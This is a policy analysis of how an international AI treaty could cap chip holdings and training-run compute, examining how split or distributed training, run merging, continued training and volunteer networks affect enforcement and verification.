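Once several sites can train one model together, a treaty needs limits that apply wherever the chips are. In principle, splitting a run across sites evades neither a cap on chips held nor a cap on each run. But a cap on chips held that is loose enough for ordinary use also allows very large runs, and a cap on each run works only if inspectors can tell what the chips are computing and which computations belong to the same model.

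### Why a stock cap still binds a split run

At 30% utilisation, one H100 performs about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 10,600 H100s for a year, whether they are at one site or spread across many.

Splitting usually raises that number, because the operator needs extra computation to get an equally good model. At an illustrative compute efficiency of 40%, which is about what Epoch AI's rule gives for 100 replicas, matching a single-cluster run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 26,400 H100s for a year. The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes.

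| Single-cluster run, or its equal | One cluster, 100 days | One cluster, one year | Split run, one year | Split run, 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 H100s | 106 | 264 | 130 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 1,060 | 2,640 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,600 | 10,600 | 26,400 | 13,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 386,000 | 106,000 | 264,000 | 130,000 |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, and an operator who could train entirely with 8-bit numbers would need half as many chips.

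In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman concludes that a chip register is especially effective against split runs, because an evader has to obtain more chips than a lawful developer would need. In the paper's simulation of a 10^25 FLOP run over ordinary broadband, the hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster. This factor is uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 replicas.

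The extra demand for chips also depends on how the operator splits the run. Google's tests with eight learners are compatible with an efficiency loss of about a fifth, which would raise the 10,600 chips only to about 13,200. A cap on chips held therefore constrains an evader with hundreds of small sites more than one with a few large sites.

A stock cap does not limit time, and a patient operator can do more with the same chips. Rahman estimates the longest run worth attempting with a formula from Epoch AI. If a developer trains for too long, a rival who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will finish first. The limit is:

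longest useful run = 1 / (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Yearly growth is now 1.37-fold for hardware, threefold for software and 3.5-fold for spending, so the growth rates sum to 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25, or about 2.67. This makes the longest useful run 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a treaty yearly growth would fall to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. The growth rates would then sum to about 0.49, and the longest useful run would be 740 days.

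The treaty rates are guesses, although Rahman discussed them with Scher and colleagues. If they are roughly right, a treaty that slows progress also makes it possible to complete a forbidden run with fewer chips. A drafter who set a cap on chips held by assuming that runs last 100 days would underestimate the largest possible run by a factor of seven. But inspectors and informants would have much longer to discover a two-year run.

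The cap on chips held also depends on how complete the register is. Rahman warns that an evader could add older, unregistered chips to registered ones, since newer training methods can mix hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. If registers missed 1% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in December 2025, about 157,000 would be unaccounted for. One operator with all of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 25 days.

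### How much a workable stock cap would allow

The number of chips that states would want for ordinary use is already enough for a large training run. In an example by Scher and Thiergart, a pod of 128 H100s running a 405-billion-parameter model processes 40,000 input tokens per second. At that speed, serving ten million people who each submit 50,000 tokens a day would take about 145 pods, or 18,500 H100s, even if demand were constant and the model produced no output. In a year, the same chips could perform about 1.75 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which is above the thresholds in both European and Californian law.

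A state with one million H100s, about 6% of the world total in December 2025, could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which exceeds the highest proposed cap on each run. It could also complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year with about 1% of its chips, without any visible change in the number of chips it holds.

A cap on chips held could replace a cap on each run only if it were very low. It would have to be below 106,000 H100s to prevent a single-cluster run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, and below 106 to prevent one of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed cap on a run. Fewer than 106 chips would not be enough for a large hospital group, let alone a country.

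However, a cap on chips held does limit how quickly a state could train a dangerous model after abandoning the treaty, which gives other governments time to respond. The time the state would need is often called breakout time. A state with a million H100s would need at least 39 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, and one with 100,000 would need more than a year.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place may make breakout time too short. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft would still let states keep their chips, so that people can go on using existing models, and would rely on verification and enforcement instead. It would also move chips into fewer declared facilities, which other states could watch and, as a last resort, disable.

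Arms control offers a precedent for limiting how much each side holds. The 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union at most 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Warheads have no civilian use, so a low limit did not disrupt civilian work. But the chips used to train AI models can also run them for civilian purposes, such as answering a doctor's questions, so a low cap on chips could disrupt that work.

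A chip that could run models but not train them would remove much of this conflict, because the cap could apply only to chips that can train models. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies governments should begin developing early. Until such chips exist, any cap has to cover both training and running models.

Export controls already work as a cap that some states impose on the number of chips others hold. Kryś and colleagues expect them to remain useful because splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. They add that the largest companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps their smaller rivals, and can better afford the fast memory that makes up almost half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls could also cover memory speed and the equipment that links chips within a machine.

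This is a good argument that countries with more chips will keep their lead. It is weaker support for an absolute limit, because a country far behind the leaders can still own 10,600 H100s.

### Why a run cap does not depend on location

A cap on each training run limits the total number of operations, so the limit is the same whether the run uses one site or 20 linked sites. The rule doesn't have to define a cluster, set a minimum link speed or list which buildings count as one cluster. It also lets companies use as many chips as they like to run existing models.

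The draft by Scher and colleagues also specifies how to count operations at different precisions. It uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. Under a stock cap measured by 16-bit speed, an operator could double the computation by training with 8-bit numbers, without adding a chip.

Compliance with a cap on each run is hard to verify. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and American thresholds have relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical check that the figures are accurate or that every run is listed.

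Scher and colleagues would require anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes a more automatic system. Those responsible for large computing facilities would report their computation to a national agency and an international one. The hardware would also send usage data to those responsible for the facility and directly to the international agency. Current chips do not have this kind of secure metering, as the previous section explained.

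These procedures would work well for declared runs, including declared split runs, but they would not reveal secret ones. The nearest precedent in arms control is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each. Seismometers can detect and roughly measure an underground explosion from another country. Training produces no comparable signal, especially when it is spread across small groups of chips at many sites.

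Even small undeclared groups can matter. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilisation perform 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days, so a cluster just within the draft's size limit could pass the reporting threshold every month without giving inspectors a reason to visit.

This explains why Scher and colleagues combine several rules. Inspectors use registration to find the large groups of chips, and without it they would not know where to start enforcing a run cap. The run limits determine what those chips may be used for. Without them, a 10^27 FLOP run would be lawful in any declared building. A separate clause forbids owners from linking small unregistered groups for prohibited training.

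### Deciding what counts as one run

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads to avoid oversight. In their main example, a customer divides a run among several cloud companies that each see only a part. The parts still legally count as one run, but nobody has the records to add them up.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a cloud company can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, but several companies would struggle to combine their data to detect a run split among them. The paper adds that this is not too worrying, because a customer would have difficulty finding more than ten providers with enough capacity, and future models would require still more capacity.

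That reassurance depends on the threshold. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, each of ten providers would have to supply about 3,900 H100s, an order that any of them would notice. For 10^24 FLOP, each would supply only 39, or about five standard servers. A 2025 article in Transformer suggests that governments could set up a programme for cloud companies to share information about such customers. At the lower threshold, the programme would have to cover many small orders.

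Other ways of dividing the work are harder to deal with, because each part may itself be a lawful run. Ansari cites four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found in run thresholds. In the first three, a developer continues training an existing model, transfers abilities from a larger model, or enlarges a model after its first round of training. In the fourth, the finished model computes for longer on each question, which can improve its answers without adding to the training total. The table covers the first three, along with splitting among providers and merging.

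| Practice | What a separate count of each run misses | Possible rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting one run among cloud companies | Nothing in law, but no company sees the total | Companies share customers' totals | Competitors in different countries must exchange records |
| Continuing a finished model | The computation already spent on it | Add all training of the same model | Many public models are already above the strictest cap |
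| Enlarging a model | The training of the smaller version | Add both stages | Inspectors need records of the first stage |
| Merging separately trained copies | The computation spent on the other copies | Count every copy, and their shared origin once | Inspectors need the history of each copy |
| Learning from a larger model's answers (distillation) | The larger model's training | Count some or all of that training | Developers may not know where a text came from |

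Merging is the clearest example of why the definition of a training run matters for split runs. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This explicitly includes large searches for the best training settings, but does not specify when two processes are parts of one run. An operator using DiLoCo at 20 sites could argue that each replica is a separate run and that the sites merely merge the results every half hour. Few inspectors would accept this for replicas that synchronise throughout the day. The argument is more plausible for teams that train their own versions for months and merge them once.

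A treaty could avoid the question of what counts as one run by capping the total computation behind each finished model. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Two teams each take a copy, train it on different data with another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and merge the results. No single run exceeds the cap, but the merged model took (6 + 3 + 3) × 10^23 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which does. The rule must also say that shared work counts once, because inspectors who added the full history of both copies would count the base model twice and get 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

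Merging works less well with more versions or longer separate training, so a developer cannot build an arbitrarily large model by merging hundreds of small lawful ones. This limits the loophole, but nobody has measured by how much at the scale of the proposed caps.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A cap that counted all the compute used to make a model would forbid even the smallest adjustment to these models. The draft instead sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

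However, it is unclear from the draft's definitions and its article on training whether several rounds of further training count together toward that limit. A developer could train a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then continue it ten times with 9 × 10^22 each. The total would be 1.8 × 10^24, nearly twice the cap, without any single run breaking a limit. Inspectors could object, because each continuation is large enough to need their approval. A sentence in the draft requiring the compute of successive runs on the same model to be added together would be a firmer safeguard.

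Distillation is harder to address. Counting a larger model's training compute toward the student model's total would catch a developer who deliberately uses the larger model as a teacher. But web pages now contain large amounts of text written by AI models, and no developer could trace all of it.

A treaty could also limit the total compute one party uses for training in a year. The "FLOP caps" in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* restrict researchers and developers in a similar way. With an annual budget of 10^25 FLOP, a company could train ten models with 10^24 FLOP each or a hundred with 10^23 each. Even if it could merge everything it trained that year, the merged model would have taken no more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Inspectors would not have to decide where one run ends and another begins, although they would still have to distinguish training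 from other work. The budget would also restrict research that a cap on each run would allow, such as a large number of small experiments.

### Whether computing is too general to limit

Some critics doubt that any of these limits has the right target. Mueller (2024), in *It's Just Distributed Computing: Rethinking AI Governance*, rejects "AI" as a useful name for something governments could regulate. He sees it as a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, with no governance problems of its own. He uses three short case studies to argue that large machine learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same public concerns then. If he is right, a government that set out to control AI would have to control computing in general, which he considers unrealistic.

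Split training strengthens part of this objection. When every large model needed one enormous cluster, regulators could single out facilities that ordinary computing did not use. Contributors have since trained Pluralis-8B on gaming cards over home connections, so the equipment used for training now overlaps with what people already own.

A cap on chips or runs requires governments to measure one quantity, not to regulate every use of AI. Very few owners now have enough chips to reach a high threshold. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP, for example, takes 10,600 H100s. With high-end gaming cards, which are each a twelfth as fast, it would take about 127,000, before any loss from splitting the run.

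Mueller's argument is much stronger at low thresholds. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,300 of the same gaming cards for a year, which a volunteer project could plausibly recruit. Better algorithms would push thresholds lower still, and Scher and colleagues expect that without restrictions on research, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so. They agree with Mueller on that point, and it is one reason their draft restricts research as well as computing.

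Hyperdimensional's commentary *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* predicts that training across several data centres could begin to challenge threshold-based regulation. It compares this with OpenAI's o1 models, which would probably have escaped SB 1047, a California bill meant to cover the next generation of frontier models. The prediction is right about thresholds on clusters but too broad for thresholds on runs, because splitting a run makes its total compute harder to check without reducing it.

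### A volunteer network, a company and a state

How well each cap works depends on who is training the model. The table compares three operators on the assumption that the cap on chips held is loose enough to allow large-scale ordinary use.

| Operator | Chip-stock cap | Run cap |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer network | Has almost no effect, because each contributor owns few chips | Applies to the run, but the treaty must say who is responsible |
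| Company with 20 campuses | Works if the rule adds the campuses together, but restricts services to customers | Works if the company's records are complete |
| State with a million H100s | Slows a breakout but does not prevent a large run | Depends on checking nearly all the state's chip use |

A cap on chips held, if written for states or large companies, would not affect any of the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B, because a standard site had about 20 H100-equivalents. Yet the run's settings imply a combined speed of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about 165 days.

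A run cap covers such a network, and the network's public recruiting makes the run easy to find, but enforcing the cap is harder. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state must prevent people under its jurisdiction from conducting training runs above the limit. If the 17 sites were in ten countries, every government could say that only a small part of the run took place on its territory. The draft would be clearer if it made each state responsible for any contribution to a forbidden run, however small.

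Epoch AI concludes that volunteer projects limit the scale of models that regulation can reach, at least while enforcement relies on large data centres. In 2025, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. That still fits the evidence, since no volunteer network has come close to frontier scale. But it gives little reassurance about a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because training Covenant-72B used about half that amount.

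The choice is easiest for the company in the standard example, which has 100,000 H100s at 20 sites. A cap of 50,000 chips held would halve its business of running models for customers but still let it complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 77 days. A cap on each run would prevent that run without affecting the business.

Checking the run cap is also most practical when the developer is a company, because a government can examine its suppliers, staff and accounts. Heim and Pilz argue that governments can track the dozen or so companies able to train frontier models. That argument supports a register of who owns chips, which would not require limiting how many each owner holds. The run cap is weakest for reinforcement learning, which researchers understood less well, according to Erdil.

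Neither cap alone is enough to constrain a state. A state that declared all one million of its H100s and stayed within its cap on chips held could still assign 1% of them to a secret run for a year, possibly with help from its own regulators. Other governments would have to check how the state uses its declared chips as well as count them, because only the count could reveal that the state had hidden others.

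Rahman's assessment of countermeasures shows the same difference. Chip registers with location checks are rated "high" against non-state operators and "medium" against states. Whistleblower programmes fall from "high" to "low", because one country's programme cannot easily reach people working on another state's secret project. These ratings are judgements without measurements behind them, but lower ratings against states are plausible because a state, unlike a company, can use its own police to protect a run.

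Large powers therefore have the strongest reason to use both limits in a treaty. The cap on chips held gives other governments more time to respond if a state breaks out, and the cap on each run forbids training runs that a state could otherwise do with the chips it may lawfully hold. For companies and volunteers, a run cap and a register of large owners would give most of the same protection without limiting how many chips anyone holds.

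### Where a cluster limit still helps

Limiting the size of undeclared clusters still makes large secret runs much harder to organise. A year-long split run equal to 10^26 FLOP would need 26,400 chips, spread over 1,650 sites if every undeclared site has to stay within 16 H100s. Each site would need a room, electricity and someone to install and repair the machines. Rahman argues that the number of potential informants grows with the number of sites. It may not grow in proportion, because one technician could look after several sites, but an operation of this size would still be hard to keep secret.

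The effect is much smaller at low thresholds. A split run equal to 10^24 FLOP would need 264 chips for a year at the same efficiency, or 17 sites, which a small organisation could manage. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a cluster limit of 16 H100s with a run cap of 10^24 FLOP, so its cluster limit adds only a little protection against a split run.

A size limit on every cluster would also push lawful owners to scatter their chips, giving inspectors more places to visit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires states to move all covered clusters into declared facilities, and its technical body could demand further consolidation if there were too many sites to monitor. However, a state that abandoned the treaty could then start training at once on its large declared clusters, without the losses of a split run.
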